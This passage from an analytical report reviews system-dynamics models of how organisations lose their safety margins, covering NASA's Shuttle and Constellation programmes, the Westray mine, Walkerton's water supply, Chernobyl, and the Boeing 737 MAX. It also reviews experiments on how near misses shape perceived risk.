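| Ageing and maintenance | The effective age of the vehicles | Launch rate, maintenance, upgrades |
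| Incident learning | How many problems people report, investigate and fix | Fear of reporting, workload, schedule pressure |
| Safety efforts | How well safety staff find hazards and deal with them | Money, skills, lessons from earlier incidents |
| Technical risk | How often anomalies and accidents occur | Vehicle age, inspections, safety efforts, the kind of repairs |

In the simulation, after the Shuttle has flown for several years without an accident, managers come to see the programme as a success. They expect more launches, begin to treat the Shuttle as a proven vehicle, and give safety a smaller share of the budget. The extra launches age the vehicles faster unless maintenance keeps up. Engineers have less time to investigate each problem, so they more often repair the symptom and leave the cause. These changes all add to the risk on later flights.

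In the model, managers and engineers also judge risk from different evidence. Managers base their estimates on successful launches and accidents, while engineers base theirs on the number of problems reported and addressed. The two estimates can therefore differ widely. This gives the model the gap between actual and perceived danger that Vaughan's account of normalisation requires.

Stephen Friedenthal, a graduate student in the group, later built an interface that would let managers use the model like a flight simulator. By then the model had grown to more than 700 variables.

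The group tested each part before connecting it to the others. Experts on NASA and on safety culture reviewed the parts, and the modellers ran each one alone to check that its results were reasonable. They also removed important feedback loops and checked that the part behaved as expected without them. For example, the safety budget should stay constant if nobody puts pressure on it.

Such tests catch mistakes in the equations, but they don't show whether real managers cut safety budgets as quickly as the simulated ones do. The modellers also had to choose the shapes of the curves that define many of the model's links, such as the one that converts perceived success into higher expectations.

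Leveson and colleagues wanted to understand which technical and organisational factors raise the level of risk, and how much each one contributes. They said they were not doing risk assessment, which would mean calculating how likely an accident was.

### Short-lived reforms and a tipping point

The group ran the Shuttle model for 1,000 simulated months, or about 83 years. After an accident, concern for safety briefly rose above concern for performance. Attempts to fix underlying causes lasted about as long as the Shuttle was grounded. The risk dipped slightly and then kept rising, partly because the vehicles were ageing and the programme had put off maintenance. This result is worse than that of the small worked model in the previous section, where restoring the old launch standard always brought the hazard back down.

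Risk rose quickly when the simulated programme fixed only the symptoms of its problems, and stayed lowest when it fixed only the underlying causes. A mixture of the two gave a result in between, because the group had assumed a fixed budget, so money spent on symptoms was no longer available for causes.

They also varied how much work NASA gave to contractors. More contracting barely changed the risk until it reached a tipping point, beyond which risk rose steeply. NASA's own staff have to oversee the contractors' safety work and make sure it fits together. NASA can absorb more contracting without much harm while it has enough experienced people to do this, but once it has too few, the work is not done adequately.

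The tipping point should worry a manager who moves work to contractors gradually, because each step appears harmless and makes the next one look harmless too. But the published results label the levels of contracting only from low to very high, so NASA could not have used them to work out how close it was to the tipping point. Dulac, Owens and colleagues (2007), in *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis*, argue that the exact number is often less important than knowing that a tipping point exists. That is reasonable for someone designing an organisation, but it doesn't much help a manager decide whether to sign one more contract.

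### Analysing the Independent Technical Authority

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA set up an Independent Technical Authority to control technical requirements and any waivers from them. Programme managers could then no longer relax technical requirements in order to meet a launch date. Under NASA's plan, senior engineers called technical warrant holders would make these decisions. They would have their own budgets and report outside the programmes. They would rely on "trusted agents", engineers who also had ordinary project work.

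The MIT group first added a rough version of the Authority to the Shuttle model. They assumed that it would work well: it would have highly regarded staff and more power, people would report problems to it without fear, and it would judge proposed repairs without bias. Risk was lower with the Authority than without it, but still rose over time. After seeing the results, NASA's Office of the Chief Engineer asked the group to analyse what could go wrong with the real plan.

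They did this in 2005, beginning with the control chart. The plan described the new organisation clearly enough for them to trace each safety requirement to the people responsible for it. They found some omissions and some cases where two officials had overlapping duties and might come into conflict.

The group next considered four general ways the Authority could fail. It might approve something unsafe, or block something safe and lose support within NASA. It might take too long to decide. Or it might make good decisions that had no effect on how NASA built and flew its vehicles. The group then applied these to each official's responsibilities. For example, because the Chief Engineer was responsible for technical standards, they asked what would happen if he never created them, created inadequate ones, let outside pressure weaken them, or failed to update them.

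This produced a list of 250 risks, most of which seemed important. The group sorted them into immediate concerns, longer-term concerns, and those that NASA's standard processes could handle. About three-quarters of the risks corresponded to variables in the simulation. The group could rate these risks as low, medium or high in sensitivity by how much the variables changed from run to run.

### Two hundred simulated Authorities

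For the simulation, the group replaced the safety-status submodel with a submodel of the Authority. They then ran the model 200 times, each time setting the Authority's parameters at random within 30% of their baseline values.

In more than 75% of the runs, the Authority succeeded for a long time. It quickly became as effective and credible as the model allowed, then declined slowly. Safety had started to look like a solved problem, so managers moved resources to more urgent work and the quality of safety analyses fell. The decline eventually levelled off, and risk stayed low for most of the 83 years.

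In the remaining runs, the Authority also gained influence at first, but then collapsed because it lacked the resources, staff or support to keep up its work. As it lost credibility it became less effective, and beyond a tipping point this decline became self-reinforcing. Accidents became frequent. The simulated managers then gave safety more money, but by then the Authority had lost too much credibility to use it. Its staff were overwhelmed and issued many waivers so that the Shuttle could continue to fly.

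The 75% in the first result is the share of simulated runs that ended well, not the probability that the real Authority would succeed, and it depends on the range from which the group drew its numbers. As an invented example, suppose the Authority succeeds exactly when its staffing is no more than 15% below the baseline. If all values within 30% of the baseline are equally likely, 75% of the runs succeed. With a range of 25% the share rises to 80%, and with a range of 50% it falls to 65%. If the group set the baseline 15% too high, correcting it would lower the share to 50%. To treat any of these shares as a probability, one would need to know how likely the different staffing levels were at NASA.

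The group also varied only the parameters of the Authority, so the 200 runs do not account for uncertainty about the other submodels or the feedback loops themselves. For example, if real engineers go on respecting an Authority that has lost a few arguments, the collapse may be much rarer than it was in the simulation.

A serious accident occurs late in the successful runs, at around month 850. In 2005, Dulac and colleagues linked it to the ageing of the Shuttle and its infrastructure, which creates problems that even a good Authority finds hard to eliminate. According to the 2007 report, the group deliberately added the accident, so it shows how the simulated organisation responds to a shock. It is not evidence that an accident would happen at that age.

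The runs show that if credibility, staff quality and effectiveness reinforce each other roughly as the model assumes, fairly modest differences in how NASA set up the Authority could lead to either lasting success or collapse. The two outcomes would look alike in the early months, so NASA could learn little from a promising start about which one to expect.

### Which measures give an early warning

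NASA needed to tell these cases apart before accidents began, so the group looked for leading indicators in the runs where the Authority collapsed.

Each waiver records that NASA is flying with a requirement unmet. In the simulation, waivers were a lagging indicator of risk. They began to pile up only when risk was already rising fast, as overloaded staff tried to keep the Shuttle flying. Waivers may still come before an accident, as they did before Challenger. A growing number is a reason for alarm because the danger has already increased by then.

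The number of incidents under investigation responded earlier. Dulac and colleagues presented it as a promising leading indicator, although in their simulations it rose at the same time as risk, not before it. Such a measure would still be very useful because nobody can observe risk directly. The group acknowledged that, like other incident counts, it depends on honest reporting. They suggested checking it against NASA's separate database of reported problems, and thought managers would almost certainly need to use several measures together.

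Investigations can also add to the problem. When more incidents arrive, the Authority's workload rises (plus), its staff investigate faster (plus), they resolve more incidents (plus), and the number still open falls (minus). One minus sign makes this a balancing loop. But trusted agents also have project work. As the load grows, they start to cut corners, which leads to poorer repairs. Eventually they have more than they can handle, and additional work reduces the number of incidents they can resolve. That link changes from plus to minus, so the loop now has two minus signs and becomes reinforcing.

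This can happen abruptly. Suppose, for illustration, that ten incidents arrive each month, and that staff can close twelve a month when 30 or fewer are open but only eight when more are open. With 25 open, the backlog shrinks by two a month. But if 18 incidents arrive in a month that starts with 25 open, the backlog rises to 31 and then grows by two every month, even though arrivals have returned to ten. Rudolph and Repenning's model of interruptions has a similar tipping point. Dulac and colleagues concluded that NASA should consider spreading technical decisions among more people.

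The group thought the best early indicator might be the health of the Authority itself, because in the simulation this was closely related to when risk began to rise sharply. Nobody can measure its health directly, but NASA could track whether it could still recruit the agency's best engineers. People inside an organisation know which jobs carry prestige, so if good candidates stop applying and experienced staff start to leave, the Authority may be losing influence well before the number of waivers rises. All of these indicators came from simulated histories, and the group said more work was needed to find out how well they performed in the real organisation.

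The analysis also found a weakness that can be understood without a simulation. NASA had protected the warrant holders from schedule and budget pressure, but not the trusted agents, who still worked for the projects. The Authority depended on safety analyses that came largely from people outside it, so poor analyses could undermine its decisions even though the warrant holders were independent.

### Schedule pressure in the exploration programme

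In 2006 the NASA directorate responsible for Constellation, the programme to replace the Shuttle and return astronauts to the Moon, asked the group for a model of its own. The problem differed from the Shuttle's because the directorate was still designing its spacecraft. It had no launches or accidents to learn from, and any hazard left in the design would be very hard to remove later.

The group collected better evidence this time. Over three months they interviewed 44 NASA employees in 41 sessions, and in 38 of these they showed the interviewees part of the model and asked them to correct it. They took budget and workforce figures from public sources. Someone who had not helped build the model tested it with extreme parameter values. The tests exposed some errors in its logic and showed that several disputed points hardly affected the results. The interviews make the model's assumptions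 more credible, although these assumptions still reflect the opinions of people inside NASA.

Dulac and colleagues explain the main loops using an example project of 1,000 tasks that managers plan to finish in 100 months. In month 30, the project loses 20% of its workforce capacity. If managers apply pressure in proportion to the current delay, the project falls behind by less than it would without pressure, but never quite catches up. If they also consider how long it has been behind, it does catch up.

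The group then added burnout. Tired people work more slowly, and the project no longer gets back on schedule. They also make small mistakes, so more tasks need redoing. Finally, the group let schedule pressure lower the priority of safety and of systems integration (making the parts of the spacecraft work together). Managers under pressure concentrate on hardware they can deliver, and problems that early analysis would have caught come back later as rework. Adding this effect increased the share of tasks that needed rework roughly tenfold. The pattern resembles Repenning and Sterman's capability trap, with safety analysis in place of maintenance.

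When managers in the model responded to delays by enforcing the schedule very aggressively, the completion time changed by less than 2% and the cost changed little, but safety fell greatly. Giving high priority to safety analyses made the spacecraft safer and reduced cost, because engineers had fewer designs to correct.

This suggests that managers can apply strong schedule pressure and gain almost nothing. However, strong pressure combined with a low priority for safety also reduced cost in the model, because the project finished somewhat earlier with a less safe spacecraft. That could appeal to a manager who cared only about the development budget. Several interviewees also said that some schedule pressure is good for people, and that they lose motivation without any. The model supports a case against excessive pressure, particularly where safety work has a low priority.

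"Safety" here is an index that Dulac and colleagues calculated from the share of hazard analyses that engineers used in the design, the quality of those analyses, and the share of designs that fully met the safety requirements. A spacecraft that scores twice as high would not necessarily have half as many accidents. The group warned readers against concentrating on specific numbers. The "less than 2%" is best read as a sign that the schedule hardly improved, and the loss of safety as a sign that pressure crowded out safety work.

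Other scenarios compared ways to protect that work. The group varied the workload from six to ten years' worth in an eight-year programme, and varied resources by 20% either way. Programmes with generous reserves finished sooner and scored higher on safety. Giving the safety staff more power also improved safety considerably, but it slightly raised cost and completion time because managers found it harder to accept an unsolved problem and move on. Appointing highly respected engineers to safety jobs had a large benefit and cost very little.

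Replacing less than 2% of the requirements every year was almost as harmful as replacing up to 20% every five years. This matters for managers who expect trouble from a major redesign but routinely approve minor changes.

### What became of the Authority

NASA did not keep the Authority in its original form. Dulac and colleagues reported in 2007 that the first design was meeting "policy resistance", their term for side effects that delay, weaken or defeat a reform. The charts they showed interviewees in 2006 already placed technical authority with the chief engineers of programmes and with senior specialists at NASA's centres. In 2007, new NASA rules for managing space projects divided technical authority among the agency's engineering, safety and medical organisations.

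NASA's actual history matches neither pattern in the 200 runs. In the model, the Authority could gain or lose credibility, but NASA could not replace it. The real NASA changed the structure before anyone could learn whether it would have lasted, so its history neither confirms nor refutes the model.

The Shuttle's later safety record doesn't settle the matter either. It flew 22 more times without losing another crew before NASA retired it in 2011. But two of its first 113 flights had ended in disaster, and at that rate it would still have had about a 68% chance of completing the last 22 safely. Constellation offers even less evidence, because the US government cancelled it in 2010, before it carried any astronauts.

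## Models of other accidents and workplaces

The Shuttle models describe one agency flying an unusual vehicle. Researchers have used the same method to model a coal mine, a town's water supply, a nuclear power station, an ordinary workplace, and emergencies that get out of control within hours.

### The Westray coal mine

On 9 May 1992, methane and coal dust exploded in the Westray mine in Nova Scotia and killed 26 miners. The mine had been operating for about a year. It had a "take-or-pay" contract with a local power company, which had to pay for up to 275,000 tonnes of coal a year whether it needed the coal or not. If the mine failed to deliver, the power company owed nothing. Cooke (2002) built a simulation around this contract in *A System Dynamics Analysis of the Westray Mine Disaster*, using the public inquiry's report and two books about the disaster.

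The model's main stocks are the mine's capacity, its backlog of orders, the number of miners and their total experience. Two more stocks represent managers' and miners' commitment to safety. In the central reinforcing loop, an incident such as a roof fall puts part of the mine out of use. Production falls behind, so managers push harder for coal and give safety less attention. The mine becomes more dangerous and has more incidents. In a second reinforcing loop, experienced miners leave a dangerous mine and novices replace them. By late 1991, only 15 of Westray's 70 miners had certificates to work in a coal mine.

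Westray therefore deteriorated differently from the Shuttle programme. NASA's managers grew more confident because their flights came home safely, whereas the mine's managers faced constant roof falls, and the damage made them more desperate to produce coal.

Incidents also have the opposite effect in the model, since they cost money and frighten people. Leaving out some short delays, managers adjust their commitment to safety towards this target:

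target = current commitment × (I / D)^0.4

Here, I is the incident rate and D is the managers' drive to produce, both as multiples of their normal values. Commitment stops changing when I equals D. If managers are trying to produce coal at seven times the normal rate, their commitment keeps falling until incidents are seven times as frequent as normal.

A weekly target seven times the normal one is not extreme in this model. Orders arrive at 5,500 tonnes a week, and the normal backlog is 22,000 tonnes. If the backlog grows to a year's orders, 286,000 tonnes, managers try to clear the extra 264,000 in eight weeks. That adds 33,000 tonnes a week to their usual target of 5,500, raising it to 38,500.

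Cooke first ran the model with one incident a week, each destroying 1% of the mine's capacity. The backlog grew and commitment to safety fell, but production was back to normal within two years. Incidents and commitment continued to rise and fall for several more years. Cooke acknowledged that the model might be oversensitive, but as a former safety director at a chemical company, he had seen managers launch safety campaigns after serious losses and then lose interest.

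In Cooke's worst case, there were four incidents a week and each destroyed 5% of capacity. Within a year, the mine had lost two-thirds of its capacity and the incident rate was climbing faster and faster. Cooke treats this runaway rate as the equivalent of an explosion, which the model doesn't contain. Managers hired more miners to make up the lost production, so more people would have been underground when the mine exploded.

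Cooke then tried a "safety first" policy by lowering the exponent on D in the formula from 0.4 to 0.01 and leaving everything else in the worst case unchanged. This exponent controls how strongly production pressure erodes commitment. The mine still lost most of its capacity, but the incident rate stayed under control. He concluded that Westray could have failed as a business without killing anyone.

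The result depends heavily on the exponent. With a sevenfold drive to produce and an exponent of 0.01, commitment stops falling when incidents are 5% above normal. With an exponent of 0.3, it stops when they are 4.3 times normal. In Cooke's own run at 0.3, the incident rate no longer rose uncontrollably but swung between 15 and 50 a week. Cooke thought 0.4 looked reasonable, but nobody had measured the exponent at Westray or anywhere else. Summarizing the Westray results in *A Conceptual Model of Operational Risk*, Cooke and Rohleder (2005) noted that the same production system could operate safely or end in disaster depending on the parameters.

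In the worst case, the mine loses about a fifth of its capacity every week, from four incidents at 5% each, before anyone's commitment has slipped. Cooke called these assumptions extreme. More than 650 people had died in the coal seam before Westray opened, and he accepted that one could argue no amount of commitment would have prevented the explosion.

A smaller problem for anyone rebuilding the model is that Cooke's text gives new miners an average of 50 weeks of experience, while his list of equations gives them 100, the same as the original workforce. At 100 weeks, hiring would not dilute the mine's experience, and much of the workforce loop would disappear.

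In one of Cooke's tests, a few incidents made the simulated mine more productive, because nothing else in the model reminds managers that training matters. The mine started with a single miner. Without incidents, managers rushed to hire and neglected training, and the mine ended up needing 85 miners. When Cooke added one incident every ten weeks, managers trained people properly and 69 miners were enough.

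### Walkerton's water supply

In May 2000, heavy rain washed manure from a farm into a shallow well that supplied Walkerton, an Ontario town of about 4,600 people. E. coli and other bacteria contaminated the town's water, and about 2,300 people fell ill and seven died. In *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, Leveson (2004) used the official inquiry's findings to trace how Ontario's safeguards had weakened in the years before the outbreak.

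Her group's diagram concentrates on government oversight and leaves out the wells and pipes. Budget cuts and a political campaign against red tape reduce oversight from outside the system. Training and inspections then get worse, and the risk of infection rises. When people fall ill, the public should become less keen on deregulation, and oversight should recover. This balancing loop is the complacency archetype again, with the same long delay between the cuts and the harm.

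A second balancing loop works faster. People who suspect the water boil it or stop drinking it, which limits the outbreak, but they first have to find out that something is wrong.

A new provincial government in Ontario damaged both loops. From 1995 it cut the environment ministry's budget by 42% and laid off 900 of the 2,400 staff who monitored water and enforced environmental rules. In 1996 it closed the government's water-testing laboratories, so towns had to use private ones. Laboratories were supposed to report unsafe water to health officials under a guideline that had no legal force. The private laboratory that tested Walkerton's water in May 2000 did not know about the guideline and considered its results confidential.

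On 17 May the laboratory told Stan Koebel, who managed the town's water utility, that it had found E. coli. He told health officials that the water was fine. On 21 May they warned residents to boil their water, but only about half the town heard the warning that day.

Koebel concealed the results, and his staff had falsified records for years. But he and his colleagues believed the untreated water was safe and often drank it at the wells. They seem to have been more like Vaughan's sincere engineers than people knowingly risking other people's lives. Some of the bad practices went back 20 years, and Koebel had inherited them when he became manager.

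The diagram explains less well why the province ignored so many warnings. In 1996, hundreds of people in another Ontario town fell ill from a parasite in their drinking water. Under the loop's logic, this should have increased oversight, but the province shut down its drinking-water surveillance programme the following year. In the first four months of 2000, the laboratory that Walkerton was then using reported bacteria to the ministry five times. Each time, the ministry telephoned the utility and accepted its assurances. A model of Walkerton therefore needs to explain both why evidence of danger was scarce and why people who had it did not act on it.

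Leveson argued that a better-designed system of controls would probably have prevented the outbreak. She based this on the diagram and the inquiry's evidence, and did not simulate another policy to compare with what Ontario did. Her argument is most convincing about specific gaps, such as the unenforceable guideline, where readers can trace the consequences of a missing message.

### Two models of Chernobyl

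The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station on 26 April 1986 happened during an experiment intended to make the reactor safer. The operators were experienced and had recently won an award for keeping the reactor running for long periods. In *Lessons from the Chernobyl Nuclear Power Plant Accident*, Salge built separate models of the designers' mistakes and the operators' mistakes. In *Who is to blame, the operator or the designer?*, Salge and Milling (2006) again divided human failure into these two stages.

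The first model follows the reactor for 80 minutes. Its main stocks are water, steam, heat and neutrons, the particles that keep the nuclear reaction going. Neutrons have to slow down before they can readily split more uranium. In most Western reactors, the cooling water also slows the neutrons. This creates a balancing loop, because the reaction dies down if the water boils away. At Chernobyl, graphite blocks slowed the neutrons, and the water mainly carried away heat and absorbed some neutrons. When water boiled away, the reaction sped up, produced more heat and boiled away more water. This reinforcing loop gave operators less and less time to correct a mistake.

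In the simulation, a sudden loss of steam led to a runaway reaction unless the automatic shutdown system worked. On the night of the accident, the operators had switched that system off.

Salge's second model deals with why they might have done so. A worker has 150 tasks and 101 months' worth of resources. He completes one task a month if he follows the rules and two if he breaks them. He can't finish in time by following the rules, so he feels pressure and starts taking shortcuts. The shortcuts relieve the pressure and nothing bad happens, so he takes more. Salge calls this "flirting with disaster". The loop resembles the normalisation of deviance, except that in Vaughan's account engineers changed their official judgement of what was safe, while Salge's worker knows he is breaking a rule.

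In the simulation, the worker has an accident in month 85, follows the rules for a while, and then returns to his old habits. This produces the same sawtooth pattern as the earlier worked model.

The date of the accident depends on a threshold in Salge's equations. Accidents can happen only after the number of tasks the worker has done by breaking rules passes 90% of the number he has done properly. To finish all 150 tasks with his resources, he must do 98 by breaking rules and 52 properly, so he can't finish the job his managers have given him without crossing the threshold. Telling such a worker to be more careful would achieve little unless somebody also reduced his workload.

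The threshold is hard to defend as a description of real accidents, because under it the worker can break rules on a large scale for years at no risk and then suddenly become likely to have an accident. In a real plant each violation carries some risk, so some workers would have an early accident and learn from it.

The historical evidence for the second model has also weakened. The first Soviet account blamed the operators for a series of violations. *Three Decades after Chernobyl* describes two Soviet reports from 1991 that gave a completely different picture, and one of them contradicted the earlier claims about operator errors. Salge himself noted that, with the instruments they had, the operators may not have had a realistic chance of controlling the reactor. His account of the reactor's design is better supported than his account of the operators' habits, because a loop diagram of the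 reactor describes known physics and engineers can measure the strength of each link.

He mainly recommended designing processes so that a failure can't spread quickly. He thought only closure would be enough for the remaining reactors of this type, because the reinforcing loop was part of their basic design.

### How an ordinary workplace loses its safety margin

Lyneis and Madnick (2009), in *Preventing Accidents and Building a Culture of Safety*, modelled an imaginary workplace. They wanted relationships that would hold across many organisations, so they based their assumptions on psychological research on safety and studies of how organisations learn. The model's main stocks are the backlog of tasks, the number of staff, how closely people follow safety rules, and what the organisation has learned from incidents.

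The first simulation increased the number of new tasks by 5%. When workers' fear of injury was their only protection, they cut corners and the incident rate stayed permanently higher. When managers also enforced the rules in response to incidents, safety returned almost to its old level, and the organisation hired enough people to handle the extra work.

Then they kept the average number of tasks constant but let the actual number vary randomly, with a standard deviation of 5%. Even though there was no more work overall, safety was worse than after the permanent increase. It held up for about 20 months and then began to decline, and managers never fully restored it.

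This happens because the organisation bases its staffing on how long tasks currently take. In an invented example, a crew has 1,000 tasks a month, each needing four hours of work and one hour of safety checks, and exactly the 5,000 hours required. In a busy month it gets 1,050 tasks and fits them in by shortening the checks to 46 minutes. If its manager then plans from the time each task actually took, the crew will get only about 4,760 hours for the next 1,000 tasks, and the checks will stay at 46 minutes. After two more busy months like this, they will be down to 19 minutes. Nobody has decided that checks should be shorter, and the normal workload is still 1,000 tasks a month.

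In Lyneis and Madnick's model this takes longer, because staffing takes about six months to adjust and managers sometimes push back. But the mechanism could explain why a team that has cut corners for a year insists that it has no time to stop, which is true by then because nobody has budgeted for the checks.

The first remedy tested was a policy of high safety priority, under which the organisation hired enough people to complete every safety task, even if workers were currently skipping some. The number of incidents fell and fluctuated much less. The second remedy was learning, in which each incident led to better rules. On its own, learning helped at first, but most of the benefit disappeared within three years. As incidents became rarer, managers relaxed their enforcement, and people followed the improved rules less often. Learning worked much better when combined with high safety priority.

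Lyneis and Madnick call safety priority by far the most powerful policy. It is also expensive, because the organisation has to employ more people for the same output. Comparing it with the learning policy would be fairer if both had the same additional staff. Their graphs follow a single random sequence of busy and quiet months, so they show that small fluctuations can start a decline but not how often this would happen.

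The model still suggests that an organisation could check whether its standards are slipping by comparing the hours its safety procedures need with the hours in its staffing plan. Unlike complacency, both are things a manager can count.

### Collapse within hours

Rudolph and Repenning modelled disasters that can happen without a long decline in safety. Their cases included the 1977 collision of two airliners at Tenerife and the 1988 downing of an Iranian airliner by the American warship USS Vincennes. During a battle, the Vincennes's crew were handling conversations on several radio channels at once when one of their guns jammed. They could have managed any one of these interruptions, but not all of them together.

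The important stock is the backlog of interruptions. Its tipping point, described earlier, arises because a little pressure helps people concentrate but a lot slows them down.

A simple formula, invented here for illustration and not Rudolph and Repenning's own, shows how suddenly a crew can pass that point. Suppose a crew with S interruptions pending resolves S(10 − S)/10 of them a minute. This rate peaks at 2.5 a minute when five are pending. If 2.1 new interruptions arrive each minute, the number pending can hold steady at either three or seven. Three is stable, because if a fourth interruption comes in, the crew works faster and clears it. Seven is the tipping point, because with eight pending the crew falls further behind every minute and within about two minutes is resolving nothing.

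If arrivals rise to 2.4 a minute, the stable workload is four and the tipping point is six. This 14% increase in arrivals halves the crew's margin, although an observer would see people coping well and working slightly faster than before. Above 2.5 arrivals a minute, there is no stable workload and the crew will eventually collapse.

Nobody in this example has lowered a standard or grown complacent, and every procedure could be the same as on the first day. Investigators should therefore be careful about inferring cultural decline from a disaster, since they can nearly always find some old lapse. The two explanations also suggest different remedies. A crew past its tipping point needs interruptions reduced immediately, for example by postponing everything that can wait, and a programme to improve safety culture would come far too late.

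Slow erosion can still make sudden collapse more likely. If an organisation has cut staff for years, the same stream of interruptions will bring it closer to the tipping point. But showing that this had happened would require evidence of the cuts other than the accident itself.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The pressure in these models comes from a contract, a budget or a backlog of work, whereas for the Boeing 737 MAX it came from a competitor.

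Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its short-haul jet with more efficient engines, in December 2010. The following July, American Airlines, a long-standing Boeing customer, placed a large order with Airbus. That summer Boeing dropped its plan for an entirely new aircraft and committed to putting new engines on the 737.

The engines were larger and sat further forward than the old ones, which changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions. Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically, using readings from a single sensor at a time. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

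The US Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing employees. Like the trusted agents in NASA's Independent Technical Authority, they had to judge the safety of a product that their own employer was rushing to finish. *The Confidence Trap in Operations Management Practices* describes a loop that might help explain how a regulator comes to accept such an arrangement. As failures become rarer, the regulator trusts the company's competence more and becomes more willing to help it reduce safety measures.

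Nobody seems to have published a system-dynamics simulation of the 737 MAX programme. The loops may describe what happened, but the case doesn't test them. The timing strongly suggests that pressure from Airbus determined when Boeing acted and which kind of aircraft it chose. It is harder to show that the hurry caused the software flaw, because engineers also misjudge hazards when they have plenty of time. Airbus had also put new engines on an old design, so that choice alone can't explain the crashes. A better test would compare the MAX with earlier Boeing aircraft that faced less competition, looking at how much time engineers had for safety analysis and how often managers overruled them.

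### Which loops recur

The table includes the Shuttle models for comparison.

| Loop | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Incidents increase attention to safety, and quiet periods reduce it | Shuttle, Westray, Walkerton, Chernobyl operators, workplace |
| Pressure to produce takes time or attention from safety | Shuttle, Westray, Chernobyl operators, workplace |
| Overload slows the work that would relieve it | "Disaster dynamics", NASA's Independent Technical Authority |
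| Harmless shortcuts encourage more shortcuts | Chernobyl operators |
| Damage from incidents increases the pressure to produce | Westray |
| Staffing adjusts to corners that people have already cut | Workplace |
| People protect themselves once they learn of the danger | Walkerton's public, Westray's miners, workplace |

The first two loops appear in many of the models, but this does not establish them, because the models are not independent. Cooke's model and Lyneis and Madnick's model both take much of their structure from the same textbook by John Sterman, and Lyneis and Madnick also drew on Cooke's model and on the early Shuttle work. Modellers who start with the same templates will tend to find the same loops. These modellers also chose most of their cases because an accident had happened. The inquiries into Westray and Walkerton provide separate evidence that production or budget pressure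 displaced safety work, which makes the second loop more credible for those two sites.

The loops that appear in only one model may be just as important where they apply. The Westray loop depends on incidents that destroy production, so it would have little effect in a business where near misses cause no losses. The staffing loop could operate almost anywhere that managers plan next year's hours from last year's, and its absence from the other models may only mean that nobody thought to include it. None of the models includes a competitor, although Boeing's response to Airbus suggests that one can matter as much as anything inside the organisation.

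## Experiments and accident statistics that test the loops

Psychologists, economists and management researchers have tested several links in these models. They did not start from the modellers' templates and usually did not use system dynamics. Most tested a single link, such as whether a lucky escape leads to bolder decisions. Much of their data comes from organisations that never had a disaster.

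### Lucky escapes and perceived risk

A near miss is an event that could have caused an accident but did not, because of luck or a last defence. Deviance becomes normal in the way Vaughan described only if people treat near misses as successes.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager who had a near miss about as highly as the one who succeeded, and only the manager whose mission failed got clearly different ratings. In an organisation that judges people this way, a manager who takes a bad risk but avoids failure will probably never be told that the decision was poor.

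In a further experiment, which Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen described in *Harvard Business Review* in 2011, participants operated a simulated Mars rover. A severe sandstorm was almost certain, and driving through it carried a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. Half the participants also learned that the rover had already come through several sandstorms unharmed. About three-quarters of that group drove on, compared with 13% of the others. The screens that Dillon and Tinsley published show that both groups had the same failure data and differed only in a final paragraph about the earlier escapes.

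Driving on may have been rational. In an invented example, a participant thinks the chance of damage is either 40% or 10%, and at first finds the two equally likely. After three storms without damage, she should give the 40% figure only a 23% chance of being right, which lowers her overall estimate of the danger from 25% to 17%. Dillon and Tinsley considered this kind of updating as an explanation, but their analysis suggested that people felt safer after near misses without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure.

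This complicates the "perceived hazard" in the models. A manager could quote the correct failure rate at a launch review and still act as if it were lower, so asking managers for their estimates might not reveal the problem.

*Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) found the same effect with hurricanes. People who knew of earlier near misses were less likely to buy flood insurance. But the effect depends on what the near miss looks like. A house left undamaged by a storm seems able to withstand storms, but if a tree fell a metre from the bedroom, the house seems lucky. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) tested this distinction with hurricanes and with an oil rig in the path of a storm. People took more risks when they saw the near miss as a disaster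 that had not happened, and more precautions when they saw it as one that had almost happened.

A scorched O-ring can be read as a narrow escape or as evidence of a safety margin. Thiokol's engineers calculated how much erosion a ring could survive, and their calculation led to the second reading.

In *The day after the disaster*, Liang, Rakow and colleagues (2022) found that near misses made people slightly more cautious. They pooled seven experiments in which 841 students repeatedly chose a house in one of three simulated villages, two of them exposed to disasters. The odds stayed on the screen throughout. After a disaster hit a student's own house, the chance that the student moved in the next round rose by 45 to 53 percentage points, depending on the type of disaster. When a disaster hit neighbouring houses but spared the student's, the chance rose by 8 to 14 points. Disasters in other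 villages made no clear difference.

This result contradicts the idea that every near miss makes people complacent, but it fits the distinction that Tinsley and colleagues drew, because a ruined house next door looks like a disaster that almost happened. The measure is also rather loose, since it counts moves to another house in the same village, where the risk was the same.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* describes work by Stephen Walmsley on pilots who fly into cloud without following instrument procedures. It points to outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out. However, a 1998 field study of hurricane warnings found no "cry wolf" effect, in which people ignore a warning because earlier ones were false alarms. Dillon-Merrill (2020) argues from her own results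 that people given the same facts about a hazard judge them differently depending on the near misses they have experienced.

Most of the experiments asked individuals to make decisions about hypothetical situations. Launch decisions involve groups of experts over many years, with careers at stake, and no laboratory has reproduced those conditions. The experiments do suggest that one assumption in the models, including the small model of eroding standards earlier in this report, is too simple. That model lowers the standard by the same amount after every launch without an accident, but a launch that came visibly close to disaster might well raise it.

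### Noticing a near miss

People can only learn from a near miss if they notice it, and rare events are easy to overlook. In one laboratory test, observers watched short dashboard-camera clips and reported hazards. The share of hazards they missed was more than twice as high when 4% of the clips contained one as when 50% did. This happened without any added pressure or budget cuts, so an inspector who finds fewer faults after a quiet year may be trying as hard as before.

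Managers also influence what people report. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014), Dillon, Madsen and colleagues studied a NASA database of in-flight anomalies on unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010 to see when NASA recognised an anomaly as a near miss and when it treated the flight as a success. NASA recognised more near misses when its leaders emphasised safety over goals such as efficiency, and when they stressed the project's importance. The journal article, *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events*, presents this "safety climate" as a possible remedy for counting near misses as successes.

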